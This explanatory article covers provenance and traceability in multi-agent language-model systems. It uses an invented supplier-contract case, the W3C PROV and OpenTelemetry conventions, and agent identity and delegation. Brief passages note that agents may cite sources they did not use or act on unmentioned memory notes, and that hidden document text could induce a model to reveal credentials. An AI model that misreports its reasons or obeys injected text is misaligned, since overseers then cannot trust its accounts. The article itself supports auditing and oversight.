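# Provenance and explicability in multi-agent AI systems: tracing the inputs, actors and reasons behind an output

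## Records, causes and reasons

Provenance is a record of the data, steps and actors involved in producing something, and of the links between them. A system is explicable if people can understand its behaviour and someone can answer for it. Both provenance and explicability have become practical problems in multi-agent AI systems, where several AI agents, software tools and people contribute to one output and the recipient sees very little of what went into it.

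An agent here is a large language model (a program trained on text to produce more text) that runs in a loop with tools and memory. On each pass, the model receives text and writes either an answer or a request, for example for a web search. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. Memory is a store of notes from earlier work that the software can add to what the model reads. Agents can also send each other messages. In *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate, Collins and colleagues describe a multi-agent system as a group of artificial agents and humans who act towards shared and individual goals. They warn that the system's behaviour emerges from interactions, so examining each agent alone is not always enough to predict it.

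In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of research on tracing language-model agents, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that checking that the final answer is correct does not show which evidence supported it, whether the agent had good grounds for its tool calls or how stored memory shaped its decisions.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a purchasing officer asks a multi-agent system whether to renew a supplier's contract.

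1. A coordinator, the agent that divides up the task, assigns the work to three other agents.
2. A searcher brings back the supplier's accounts (A) and a news story about a lawsuit (B).
3. An analyst reads A and B. It also reads a note from the system's memory (M), according to which the supplier delivers late. The note is false. The analyst advises against renewal.
4. The coordinator approves the analysis.
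5. A writer, which only words the result, reports "do not renew" and cites the lawsuit.

The officer now has a recommendation that cites a news story, and the story does describe a lawsuit. Nothing in the report indicates that M exists.

### Four questions about one recommendation

The officer could ask what was present when the agents produced the recommendation, what influenced it, what supports it, and what reason the system gave for it. In casual talk, "what was this based on?" covers all four questions.

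Presence is the easiest to establish because the software that runs the agents handles every document and message and can keep a copy. A, B and M were all in the text the analyst received.

An input influenced a result if the result, or its probability, would have differed without that input. Probability matters because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to "renew" on one run and "do not renew" on the next. Suppose an engineer reruns the analyst many times and finds that it nearly always advises renewal without M, but still advises against it without A or without B. Then M influenced the advice, and the lawsuit, which the officer takes to be the cause, did not.

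A source supports a claim if its content gives good grounds for the claim, whether or not the agent relied on it. A reader can judge support by comparing the source with the claim, without knowing the history of the run. The news story supports the statement that there is a lawsuit. It also gives some grounds for ending the contract, though how much depends on what the lawsuit is about. M gives no grounds for ending the contract, because M is false.

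The stated reason is the explanation that an agent writes for its own action. Here the division of labour complicates that explanation. The writer cites the lawsuit but did not decide anything. It put another agent's finished analysis into words, so the officer reads one agent's account of another agent's advice.

With the supposed reruns, the answers come out like this:

| Input | Present? | Influenced the advice? | Supports "do not renew"? | Given as the reason? |
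|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts (A) | Yes | No | Depends on the figures | No |
| News story (B) | Yes | No | To some extent | Yes |
| Memory note (M) | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If the parties settle the lawsuit next month and the officer asks again, the system will probably still advise against renewal as long as M stays in the memory. An officer who mistook the citation for the cause would not know to look in the memory.

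Wang and colleagues base their survey on much the same separation. They distinguish a process view, which is a graph of everything that happened in a run, from a support view, which keeps the links between evidence and claims but omits the causal ones. Two different runs can have the same support view, so the evidence alone is not enough to reconstruct how an agent worked. Knowing what caused an action does not establish support either. In their example, a false memory item causes an action but supports nothing. Research has mostly examined these relations separately, and none of the benchmarks they catalogue tests the complete chain. They gathered their 71 works by following citations from fifteen starting points, so they may have missed a benchmark that does.

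### Reasons that explain, motivate and justify

Philosophers had already drawn similar distinctions for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an act, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. It adds that some reasons explain an act without favouring it or having motivated anyone. Its main example is a Chancellor (the British finance minister) who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, and an honest Chancellor may act for that reason. A corrupt one may introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, in which case the reduction in obesity still favours the tax but did not motivate her.

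The supplier recommendation could follow the same pattern. The lawsuit may be a good reason to end the contract, even if the analyst recommended ending it because of the note about late deliveries. A reason can also merely explain the advice. Suppose the software places memory notes at the top of the analyst's instructions, and this model gives extra weight to whatever comes first. The placement would help explain the advice, but it would not be the analyst's reason for giving it.

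Work on provenance can leave open whether a language model has motivating reasons in the sense that philosophers apply to people. It needs only the weaker idea of a consideration that guided the output. A stated reason is faithful if it reports what actually influenced the action, and whether agents' stated reasons are faithful needs to be tested by experiment.

Other reasons can also outweigh a normative reason. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to, and may be the stronger of the two. Likewise, the lawsuit is a reason against renewal, but strong accounts might outweigh it. So even if B had caused the advice, the writer's citation of B would not by itself show that "do not renew" is the right conclusion, because someone would still have to weigh B against A.

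M is a harder case because it is false, and philosophers tend to hold that normative reasons are facts. Some also recognise subjective reasons, which are things a person believes that might make an act reasonable even if they are false. If the analyst had no sign that M was wrong, its advice against renewal may have been reasonable given the information it had, but mistaken given the facts. The encyclopedia connects judgements relative to a person's knowledge or beliefs more closely with merit and culpability. Applied to agents, this means that a recommendation can be unjustified even though the agent reasoned well. The fault then lies with whatever wrote M and whoever left it uncorrected.

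Woodgate and colleagues draw a related distinction between causal explanations, which trace the processes that led to an event, and normative ones, which appeal to rules, commitments and prohibitions. One can explain the coordinator's approval in step 4 by citing the message that prompted it or, if company policy requires an approval before anything reaches the officer, by citing that policy. The policy would show the officer why the step exists, which the message would not.

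### Provenance in the W3C standard

Of the four questions, the one about what was present and what happened has had a general vocabulary the longest. In April 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, issued *PROV-DM*, a model of provenance that applies to any subject matter. *PROV-DM* treats provenance as a record of who and what had a part in making, shaping or delivering a piece of data or some other thing. The model has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another agent does.

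PROV uses "agent" much more broadly than AI engineers do, to cover people and organisations as well as software. To avoid confusion, it is easier to call PROV's entities, activities and agents "artifacts", "steps" and "actors", and to reserve "agent" for a language model running in a loop.

W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) illustrates the model with a newspaper article. A blogger named Betty thinks the article's chart of crime statistics contains an error, so she retrieves the article's provenance. She finds that one step combined a government dataset with a list of regions to produce data grouped by region, and a later step used that data to draw the chart. She also finds that a man named Derek carried out both steps on behalf of a company, Chart Generators Inc. Betty now knows where the error could have entered and whom to ask about it.

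The officer could trace the supplier recommendation backwards in the same way. The writing step used the analysis to produce the report, and the analysis step used A, B and M. A provenance graph shows these artifacts, steps and actors as nodes with labelled links between them, and M would be easy to see in it.

PROV also has a link for delegation, in which one actor works on behalf of another, and the second keeps some responsibility for the outcome. W3C gives the example of a student who publishes a web page for a university department. The department's instruction may matter a good deal even if the student's identity does not. In the supplier example, the analyst works for the coordinator, and the coordinator works on the authority of the officer or the officer's company. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it works.

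Under the PROV standard, a record that something was used does not prove that it affected the result. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint while making the picture, but the picture does not derive from it. For one thing to derive from another, a chain of use and production has to connect them, and the earlier thing must also have affected the later one in some way. PROV does not specify how to determine whether it did. A provenance graph can therefore correctly link the accounts to the analysis step even if they had no effect on the advice.

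### Token-flow traces

Most of what a multi-agent system can record about its own work is text. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token-flow trace is a record of the text that passed into and out of models, tools and agents. The phrase is descriptive, not the name of a standard or product, and engineers mostly speak of logs or traces. For the supplier recommendation, the trace would contain the officer's question, the coordinator's assignments, A, B, M, the analysis, the approval and the report. It would not contain measurements of what happened inside any model.

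In their survey, Wang and colleagues sort the links in a provenance graph by how each came to exist. The software that runs the agents writes some links during the run, such as the link between M and the analysis step. These recorded links, which the survey calls "instrumented", are as reliable as the log. A person or a model judges inferred links afterwards. Links that show influence or support are of this kind. For example, the log contains the analyst's message, but no entry establishes that the outcome would have changed without it. Declared links, such as the writer's citation, rest on an agent's own assertion, and the survey ranks them as the weakest.

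Agents often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a token-flow trace captures that text as well. Wang and colleagues treat it as another artifact that the model emitted, not as an observation of the computation behind the answer. A model may cite a passage that it did not use, or act on a memory note that it never mentions. Studying the computation requires measurements inside the model, which logged text cannot replace.

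In the earlier paper *Data provenance in multi-agent systems*, Sirqueira, Viana and colleagues (2018) were more hopeful about this. They collected provenance from a multi-agent system with a framework called FProvW3C and concluded from a case study that such records could make the agents' reasoning transparent. A log of the rules that fired comes close to that when a programmer has written out an agent's decision rules, but a language model has no such list of rules to log.

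### Two meanings of explicability

In research on robots and automated planning, explicability depends on an observer's expectations. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, define it as how closely a plan matches what an observer expects, given a goal that the observer knows. In their example, an observer expects a robot on a grid to go straight to its goal. The robot might do better on a longer route, because its arm sticks out and could hit a wall, but an observer who does not know about the arm sees a pointless detour. The detour is inexplicable in this sense even though the robot has a good reason for it.

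*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) defines a strict and a graded form of explicability. In the strict form, behaviour is explicable if it is one of the plans the observer would have expected; the graded form measures its distance from the closest such plan. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish explicability from predictability, the observer's ability to tell which plan the agent will carry out, and from legibility, the observer's ability to tell what goal the agent has. If several routes to the goal look equally sensible, each is explicable, but the observer cannot predict which one the agent will take.

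The supplier report does well by this standard. A purchasing officer may well expect a cautious adviser to drop a supplier involved in a lawsuit, and the report matches that expectation. The report would match it equally well whether the advice came from the lawsuit or from M.

Writers on the ethics of AI also ask for explicability, which combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). Intelligibility takes more than access to the record. Woodgate and colleagues distinguish transparency, where an observer can access the information, from interpretability, where the observer can understand it, and from explainability, where someone or something supplies reasons. A full log of the supplier run would be transparent to the officer, but the officer might still not understand it.

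The ethical sense also entered European policy through the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a High-Level Expert Group. The guidelines, as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU High-Level Expert Group on AI calls for transparency & non-discrimination* (2019), list explicability as an ethical principle alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm and fairness. The passage on explicability, reproduced in the web guide *Explicability*, calls for decisions to be explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect, because people cannot properly contest a decision without that information. It adds that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output, and that other measures, such as traceability and auditability, may then be necessary.

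Traceability is therefore a fallback when the explanation is missing. With a complete trace of the supplier run, an auditor could find M and ask how it got into the memory, even if nobody could say how the model had weighed it. A person or an organisation would still have to be accountable. The coordinator's approval in step 4 is text that one agent wrote about another agent's text, and a supplier that loses its contract over a false note cannot hold either agent to account.

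## Choosing what to record

An auditor can trace the supplier recommendation back to the false memory note M only if the software saved both the note and its link to the analysis. Unsaved text is lost once the agents finish, so whoever sets up the system must choose before the run which events to record, which artifacts to store, which links to draw between them and how much detail to keep. More detail helps a later investigation, but it also takes up storage, exposes more private information and can slow the agents down.

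### What one model call should leave behind

The central event is the model call, which happens on each pass of an agent's loop. For each call, the software assembles a new input from instructions, memory notes, documents and earlier messages. The analyst's input contained the accounts (A), the news story (B) and M. The record should keep the input exactly as the software sent it. A list of the sources is not enough, because the software may have shortened a long document or reordered the notes, and either could change the result.

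To understand or repeat the call later, an engineer also needs:

- the name and version of the model that answered;
- the version of the prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the company wrote for this agent;
- the sampling settings, such as temperature, which control how much chance enters into the choice of words;
- the definitions of the tools that the model could have called;
- the full output, including any requests for tools;
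- the time of the call and its parent step, the step that led to it.

The tool definitions help explain why an agent did not do something. If the analyst had no tool for looking up deliveries, it could not check M, and the remedy is to give it one. If it had the tool but did not use it, the remedy is to change the instructions or the model.

Tool calls need their own record. According to Wang and colleagues, it should cover the tool, the arguments (the values the agent passed to it), the result and the later steps that used the result. The arguments are easy to neglect, but they can be wrong even when the tool works correctly. If the searcher had looked up the accounts of another company with a similar name, A would have been about the wrong company.

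An agent should record the source of a memory note when it writes the note. Suppose an agent wrote M three months earlier, in a different run, from an email about another supplier. If the memory store kept a link to the email, an auditor can find the mistake in minutes. Otherwise, the auditor has only the sentence about late deliveries and must check it from scratch. Wang and colleagues recommend storing the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote the note, the evidence behind it and what the agent did to that evidence, such as summarising it. All seven memory systems they rated track writing and retrieval at least indirectly, but none fully handles conflicting notes or fully checks notes against evidence.

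### What a decision record adds

A record of the coordinator's model call in step 4 would contain the analysis the coordinator read and the approval it wrote. A decision record adds the available options, the policy the software checked and the approval someone gave.

The coordinator's options matter because the officer learns very little from an approval if the software accepted no other answer, and more if the coordinator could have sent the analysis back or asked the officer for help. The policy entry should identify the version in force on the day, since the company may change its rules before anyone asks about the decision. The approval entry should include what the approver saw. A coordinator that read only the finished analysis approved its wording and argument but had no chance to object to M.

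*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for running agents under explicit permissions, keeps records of operations in a separate layer. Each entry links an operation to the permission it relied on, the policy or human approval that allowed it, and its outcome. People who must approve an operation first see a standard preview of it. The software also records each intended operation before carrying it out. If the system crashes before the result is recorded, the entry marks the outcome as unknown and the software does not automatically retry, since a retry could, for example, send a supplier a second termination letter. Old entries never count as permission for new actions. Zhang's main results concern task success and unauthorised actions, so they do not show whether an auditor would find the records easy to follow.

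### Flat logs and trees of spans

The simplest record is a flat log, a list of events in time order. For the supplier run, it would show that the searcher returned A and B, the software read M from memory and the analyst wrote its advice. The reader has to guess how these events connect. When several agents work in parallel, neighbouring entries may be unrelated. Wang and colleagues therefore do not treat "came after" as a link. Timestamps already give the order, which alone does not establish that one step depended on another.

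Engineers often organise the events into a tree of spans instead. A span records one operation, with a start time, an end time and usually a parent, the larger operation it belongs to. The coordinator's task would sit at the top of the tree, with the search, the analysis and the writing below it and individual model calls below those. An engineer could quickly see that the analysis took forty seconds, or that a failed tool call belonged to the searcher.

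OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, lists the fields to record for a model call in its draft *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. Each span must include the operation, the model's provider and, where available, the name of the requested model. OpenTelemetry recommends adding the temperature and similar settings, the number of input and output tokens, and the name of the model that actually responded, which can differ from the one requested. There is also a field for the seed, a number used to generate the model's random choices, but reusing the seed makes the same result more likely without guaranteeing it.

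In OpenTelemetry, input messages, output messages, system instructions and tool definitions are "opt-in" fields, which stay empty unless someone turns them on. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal information, and advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large.

Under the default settings, the trace of the supplier run might show that the analyst called a model at 10:42 with 6,000 tokens of input. M would be among those tokens, but the trace would not contain it. These fields are enough for an engineer who monitors costs and delays, but an auditor needs the text, and turning on text recording after the run would not recover it. Even a trace with messages may be incomplete, because the conventions allow recording software to offer filtering and truncation.

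OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extend the same approach to agents, for example with a span for creating one. All of these conventions are still changing. The database vendor Greptime (2026) lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the provider field, a span for retrieving documents and an operation for running a whole workflow. On the blog of the software vendor TrueFoundry, Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and a notice on the old page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, directs readers there. As of 21 August 2026, the conventions still had the status "Development" and the new repository had no official release. A company that keeps traces for years would benefit from storing the version of the conventions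 with each trace, because a later search by provider may otherwise miss all the traces that use the old field name.

Even a complete tree would leave out part of the supplier case. The analysis span has one parent, the coordinator's task, but the analysis used three inputs. Two came from the searcher's branch and the third from a run three months earlier, which has a separate tree. A provenance graph can link a step to any number of inputs, including inputs from other runs. It also gives each artifact its own node, so later steps can link to the result of a tool call alone, whereas a single log entry would combine the call, its arguments and its result.

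### How PROV-AGENT builds such a graph

The W3C's PROV standard supplies artifacts, steps and actors, but it has no specific types for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It defines an AI agent as a special kind of PROV actor, so one graph can hold language-model agents alongside people and organisations. A model call is a step that uses a prompt and a particular model to generate a response, which the graph attributes to the agent. A tool execution is also a step, linked by "was informed by" to each model call it drew on. The same graph records data-processing steps that involve no AI, as well as which machine ran each step and how heavily the step used it.

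Much of the terminology comes from the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which agents reach outside tools and data. A programmer adds one line, called a decorator, above the code of each tool, and the software then records the tool's inputs and outputs whenever it runs. The programmer also puts a wrapper around the language model, which saves each prompt and response along with the model's name, provider and settings, and can also save the response time. Both send their records to Flowcept, an existing open-source system that gathers such records from different machines as the work runs and combines them into one database. A tool without a decorator could leave a gap in the record. The first version records only an agent's identifier and name, although the data model has room for the versions of the tools and of the underlying AI model.

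Souza and colleagues demonstrate the approach on a project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, where researchers are developing a metal 3D printer that adjusts itself as it prints. After each layer, a physics simulation predicts the consequences of several possible settings for the next layers and a scoring routine rates them. An agent built on the model GPT-4o reads the scores and picks one. Its choice then feeds into the next decision, so a mistake on one layer can carry over to thousands of others. The graph is meant to answer five questions:

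1. Which data lie behind a given decision, back to the first sensor reading?
2. What did the agent decide for layer 2, what options did it have and how did it reason?
3. What were the prompt and the response behind a surprising decision?
4. How did a decision influence later steps?
5. Where did an error start, and how did it spread?

The answer to the second question contains most of a decision record, since the scores show the options that the agent passed over. The "reasoning" it includes is the model's written response, which may not faithfully describe how the model reached its decision. For the fourth and fifth answers, the query follows use and generation links from one decision to the next, so it finds every later decision that received the faulty one as input. It cannot determine which of those decisions would have been different without the faulty one.

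Souza and colleagues demonstrate their method in what they call a preliminary evaluation. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, so they ran the queries on a workflow that imitates the planned one. They do not report how much delay recording adds, how much storage it needs or how many errors it helped find. Their work shows that a graph can hold the answers to the first three questions, but not how well the method performs at scale.

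### Nine kinds of link

"Was informed by" is a loose link, and an auditor will often want to know more exactly how two things are connected. Wang and colleagues define nine kinds of link. They keep "use", "generate" and "derive" from PROV and define four others more strictly than PROV does. They add "support" and "contradict" because PROV has no links for comparing the content of two artifacts.

The examples below assume that, after the run, the officer finds delivery records (L) showing that the supplier was on time throughout the period M describes.

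| Link | Test | Supplier example | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Did the software supply this artifact to this step? | The analysis used M | Log |
| Generate | Did this step produce this artifact? | The analysis generated the advice | Log |
| Derive | Does this content come from copying, summarising or otherwise transforming that content? | The report derives from the advice | Judgement, or the agent's own word |
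| Update | Does the new version replace the old one in the same place? | A corrected note replaces M | Log if the memory store keeps versions, otherwise judgement |
| Trigger | Did this cause the step to happen at all? | The approval triggered the writing | Log if a rule in the software starts the step, otherwise judgement |
| Depend-on | Would the step have gone differently without this? | The analysis depends on M | Reruns or similar tests |
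| Support | Does this content, taken as given, provide enough grounds for that claim or step? | B supports "there is a lawsuit" | Judgement, or the agent's own word |
| Contradict | Is it impossible for both to be true of the same time? | L contradicts M | Judgement, or the agent's own word |
| Invalidate | Does later evidence of at least equal authority rule this out as a ground from now on? | L invalidates M | Judgement, or the agent's own word |

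Several of these relations are easy to confuse. The analysis used A, B and M, but in the hypothetical reruns it depended only on M. "Trigger" concerns whether a step happened, while "depend on" concerns how it went. This distinction matters for safeguards, because one that blocks an action prevents a step from happening, while one that tracks untrusted data looks at what shaped the step's arguments. A claim can derive from a source that does not support it, as when an agent misreads a table and reports profits as losses. Two notes can also disagree without contradicting each other, since "late in 2024" and "on time in 2026" can both be true.

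The test for support assumes that the source's content is true. A judge who reads only M and the advice could reasonably decide that late deliveries are grounds for ending a contract, and so draw a support link. Under the stricter sense of support used elsewhere in the supplier example, M supports nothing because it is false. Wang and colleagues handle such cases with the invalidate link. Once L appears, M stays in the graph but can no longer serve as a ground. Until then, the graph may show support from a false source, so a support link is only as reliable as the checks on its source.

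Wang and colleagues leave it to the people who run each review to set the threshold for "enough grounds" in advance and to report how often their judges agree. They accept that the same run can have several defensible graphs, since careful people may disagree about whether a document that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency.

### Recorded, inferred and declared links

Every link in the graph should be labelled as recorded, inferred or declared. Use and generate links are always recorded, depend-on links are always inferred, and support links can be either inferred or declared.

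The same two nodes can have both a declared link and an inferred one. When the writer cites B for the existence of a lawsuit, it declares a support link, and a judge who reads B and agrees adds an inferred link. A declared link without a matching judgement may be a citation error. An inferred link without a declared one means the agent had a good source but did not mention it. If the graph did not label each link's origin, readers could not distinguish the writer's claim to have a source from an independent check of that source.

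Whether a link was recorded or inferred also affects how to report the graph's quality. Software can check recorded links against the log, but inferred links depend on someone's judgement or an experiment, so Wang and colleagues argue that a single accuracy figure for the whole graph would be misleading. Anyone with permission to edit the database could alter both kinds of link, but protecting the record is a separate problem.

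The nine links leave out two that auditors might expect. One would connect an action to the policy that authorised it, and the other an outcome to the agent or person responsible. Wang and colleagues regard both as possible additions that the work they surveyed did not yet require. A company that needs decision records would have to add at least the link from action to policy.

### The supplier run as a graph

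In the supplier graph below, E is the misread email behind M. The graph leaves out the coordinator's assignment messages to keep the list short.

The **artifacts** are the email (E), the memory note (M), the accounts (A), the news story (B), the advice (D), the approval (P), the report (R) and the delivery records (L).

**Steps and actors:** note-taking (an agent in the earlier run), search (searcher), analysis (analyst), approval (coordinator) and writing (writer).

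**Recorded links:**

- Note-taking used E and generated M.
- Search generated A and B.
- Analysis used A, B and M, and generated D.
- Approval used D and generated P.
- P triggered writing, because the software starts the writer whenever an approval arrives.
- Writing used D and generated R.

**Declared link:**

- B supports R, according to the writer's citation.

**Inferred links:**

- Analysis depends on M, according to the reruns.
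- R derives from D.
- B supports the statement in R that there is a lawsuit.
- L contradicts M and invalidates it.

Suppose the officer asks which outputs the false note may have reached. A query starting from M finds the analysis step that used it, then the advice that step generated, then the approval and the report. If other runs also read M, the query finds their outputs too. A flat log doesn't record these links. The officer could search it for the word "late", but the report mentions only the lawsuit, so the search would miss the document that matters most. If engineers added the identifiers of each entry's inputs and outputs, the log would contain the links, and software could assemble the graph from it.

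This query returns a list of possible connections. Wang and colleagues label a connection like the one between M and R "support-candidate" when content could have travelled from one to the other but nobody has yet judged whether it lends support. The software computes these links from other links, so the survey gives them a separate origin category, "derived".

The officer might also ask what changed the advice without giving good grounds for it. This query finds inputs that the analysis depends on, excluding any that still support the advice. It returns M, because L has invalidated it. The reverse query finds sources that the writer cited but the analysis did not depend on, and it returns B. Neither query can be answered from a flat log, however long, because depend-on links come from reruns and support links come from someone's judgement.

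### What existing work covers

Few systems could produce this whole graph today. Wang and colleagues sorted the benchmarks in their survey into six families and rated each on seven capabilities. To get the top rating on provenance links, a family needed at least one benchmark that included published correct answers for three or more of the nine kinds of link, and none had one. Citation benchmarks have labels for support, benchmarks that track untrusted data through a system have labels for something close to depend-on, and debugging benchmarks have labels for the step where an error occurred. No family got the top rating for recovery either, because no benchmark measures whether an agent can repair the damage after a failure. Each rating reflects the best benchmark in the family, so a typical benchmark covers less than the rating suggests.

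Working systems show a similar pattern. Some record what agents do, others check claims against sources, and others control the flow of data into tools, but few combine these functions. This finding is less certain than the one about benchmarks, because the comparison lists only each system's main purpose and may overlook what else it can do.

Of the 71 works in the survey, 51 are peer-reviewed papers, 17 are preprints and 3 are standards. The preprints cluster in monitoring and in controlling agents as they run. Wang and colleagues advise more caution about those areas, where they also find some of the sharpest gaps. They did the rating jointly, without an independent second rater, so they cannot say how often another team would have reached the same verdicts. They also did not count the works they considered and rejected.

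### Choosing the level of detail

A record can describe a run as a whole, each step in it, each tool call, each argument of a tool call, each claim in the answer or each token. Wang and colleagues match these levels to different purposes, with whole runs for rough audits, steps for debugging, tool calls and arguments for safety controls, and claims for checking facts. Recording each token gives the most detail but takes the most resources.

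For a company that will have to explain its agents' actions later, Wang and colleagues recommend logging at the level of steps rather than at the finest level the budget allows. They would spend the rest of the budget on the means to rerun a step and on a procedure for judging support. An ordinary log of steps already yields the use and generate links, and splitting the steps into tokens adds no new kind of link. Establishing dependence requires reruns, and establishing support requires people or models to judge the texts. Without reruns, the company can reconstruct what happened but should not claim to know what caused it.

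The argument is convincing if the log includes the full text. An engineer could not rerun the analyst from a trace with only OpenTelemetry's default fields, because they leave out the analyst's input. So the company should record the full text, but in fewer, larger entries. Greptime's account of OpenTelemetry supports this. An earlier design wrote a separate event for every message, so long conversations produced many small entries that engineers struggled to search and connect. The conventions now keep a call's messages together, either on the span or in one event.

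### Storage, delay and privacy

Wang and colleagues list storage demands, privacy risks and added complexity as drawbacks of detailed records but do not measure them. Souza and colleagues give no figures either, so a company would have to measure these drawbacks on its own system.

An agent's input tends to grow during a run, because each call repeats the earlier messages. If each of *n* calls adds *k* tokens, the inputs total *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. With 50 calls that add 1,000 tokens each, the run contains 50,000 tokens of distinct text, but a log that saves every input in full stores 1,275,000, or about 25 times as much. The software can avoid most of this repetition by storing each message once and giving it a hash, a short code computed from the text. The record of a call then needs only the hashes of its messages in order, and an engineer can use them to rebuild the exact input.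 This saves less storage when long passages change between calls, for example when the software rewrites its summary of the conversation every time.

Recording need not delay the agents much if the software sends its records elsewhere while the run continues, as Flowcept does, but checks that must finish before an action do add waiting time. Establishing dependence is slower still, because each possible link needs at least one rerun, and more when the model's answers vary by chance. For the supplier analysis, which has three inputs, twenty reruns without each input and twenty with all three would take 80 model calls for one recommendation. Few companies would do this for every output, but they could do it for disputed ones if they had kept the inputs.

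Privacy is harder to reconcile with detail, because the texts that matter most to an auditor are often the most sensitive. The email behind M may name employees of a company that has nothing to do with the contract, and a trace can also contain passwords or confidential documents. Wang and colleagues suggest limiting what the software collects, who can read it and how long it stays, as well as using encryption and removing names. One practical arrangement is to keep the links and hashes in the main record and the texts in a separate store with tighter access and an earlier deletion date. After that date, an auditor could still see that the analysis used a certain note and that the note came from a certain email, but nobody could read either one or rerun the analysis. The supplier can therefore expect a full answer only until the deletion date, which legal duties to keep logs may push back.

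## Recording who acted and protecting the record

The supplier graph lists "analyst" as the actor behind the analysis step. That could refer to a language model, the program that ran the model that morning, or the department that set up the program. If the supplier disputes the decision, the company will have to tell these apart and convince the supplier that nobody has altered the record since.

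### Five actors behind one step

If the company also requires its head of purchasing to approve the termination letter before the software sends it, the record must distinguish five kinds of actor.

| Actor | In the supplier case | What to record | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that wrote the advice | Provider, name and version | Which other agents could share a fault in the model |
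| Agent instance | The analyst as it ran that morning, with its instructions, tools and memory | An identifier for the agent and another for the run | Which runs read the false note |
| Operator | The IT department, which configured the agents and runs them | The department and the version of its configuration | Who can correct the memory |
| Principal | The purchasing officer, on behalf of the company | The person, the task and the limits of the authority | Whether anyone authorised the work |
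| Approver | The head of purchasing | The person, the time and the exact text they saw | What a human being checked |

One person can fill several of these roles. A programmer who runs an agent on a laptop may be its operator, principal and approver. In a company the roles usually belong to different people, and a single "user" field in the log would mix them up.

The model's name is a poor substitute for the agent's, because all four agents in the supplier case could run on the same model, and the IT department could move the analyst to a new model without renaming the analyst.

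An approval is good evidence only if the record ties it to one exact action. Agent libOS, Zhang's design for running agents under explicit permissions, ties each approval to the agent that asked, the resource it wants to use and the precise arguments of the operation. The software checks these again just before it acts. If the writer changed the letter after the head of purchasing had approved it, the approval would no longer apply. Approval also cannot replace a missing permission, so an agent with no right to send letters could not send one even if a manager approved it.

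### Recording a chain of delegation

In the supplier run, PROV's delegation links, "acted on behalf of", connect the analyst to the coordinator, the coordinator to the purchasing officer and the officer to the company. Each link can include the step it applies to, which is useful because the officer may have authorised a review of the contract but not a letter to end it.

These links are database entries, so anyone who can write to the database can add one. A signed delegation token is stronger evidence. It is a short statement of who may act for whom, with a digital signature that the signer computes from the statement using a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the statement has been changed.

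In the supplier case, the company's login service could sign a token that lets the coordinator act for the officer on this contract until six o'clock, with permission to read documents but not to send anything. When the coordinator assigns the analysis, the service issues a second token that records the chain from the officer through the coordinator to the analyst and covers only the accounts and the memory. The accounts database checks the signature, limits and expiry time before returning any data, and copies the three names into its own log so that an auditor can trace the request back to the officer.

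The second token is narrower than the first. Zhang's Agent libOS enforces the same pattern by letting an agent pass on all or part of its permissions but never more than it has. Each permission records its issuer, holder and chain of delegation, and may also have an expiry date or a maximum number of uses.

Tokens record access better than they record purpose. The officer made the request in ordinary language, and a person or a program had to translate it into permissions. The token can prove that the analyst was allowed to read the memory, but not that the officer wanted old notes about deliveries to count.

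### Where the chain breaks

If all four agents log in to the accounts database with the same API key (a fixed password for software), the database's log will record them under one name, and nobody will be able to tell from it which agent acted. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, call such keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. A static key works for whoever holds it, doesn't identify the holder, tends to stay in use for a long time and is hard to replace. They would instead give every agent exactly one identifier and short-lived credentials that it can use only by proving that it holds a matching private key.

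Borrowed credentials cause a different error. If the analyst uses the officer's own login, the log will record that the officer opened the accounts at 10:41, even if the officer was in a meeting at the time. A delegated credential avoids this by naming both the analyst and the officer. Kasselman and colleagues also want to keep credentials out of the language model's reach, because a model that can read a password can repeat it, and an attacker could induce it to do so with text hidden in a document.

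Agents can also create other agents during a run. Suppose the analyst starts two helpers to read the longer accounts, and both finish within a minute. If they use the analyst's identifier, an auditor cannot tell which of the three misread a table. Giving each helper its own identifier requires issuing and retiring credentials automatically, because helpers start and finish too quickly for an administrator to do this by hand. Agent libOS treats each child agent as a separate process with its own identity and records which agent created it.

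The record of who acted is hardest to keep unbroken when work passes outside the organisation. The searcher may get the accounts from a data vendor whose service is itself an agent that calls further agents. Kasselman and colleagues treat such a service as a single endpoint and do not cover its internal communication. Their identifiers are unique only within a "trust domain", so another company's identifier means little without an agreement about who issued it.

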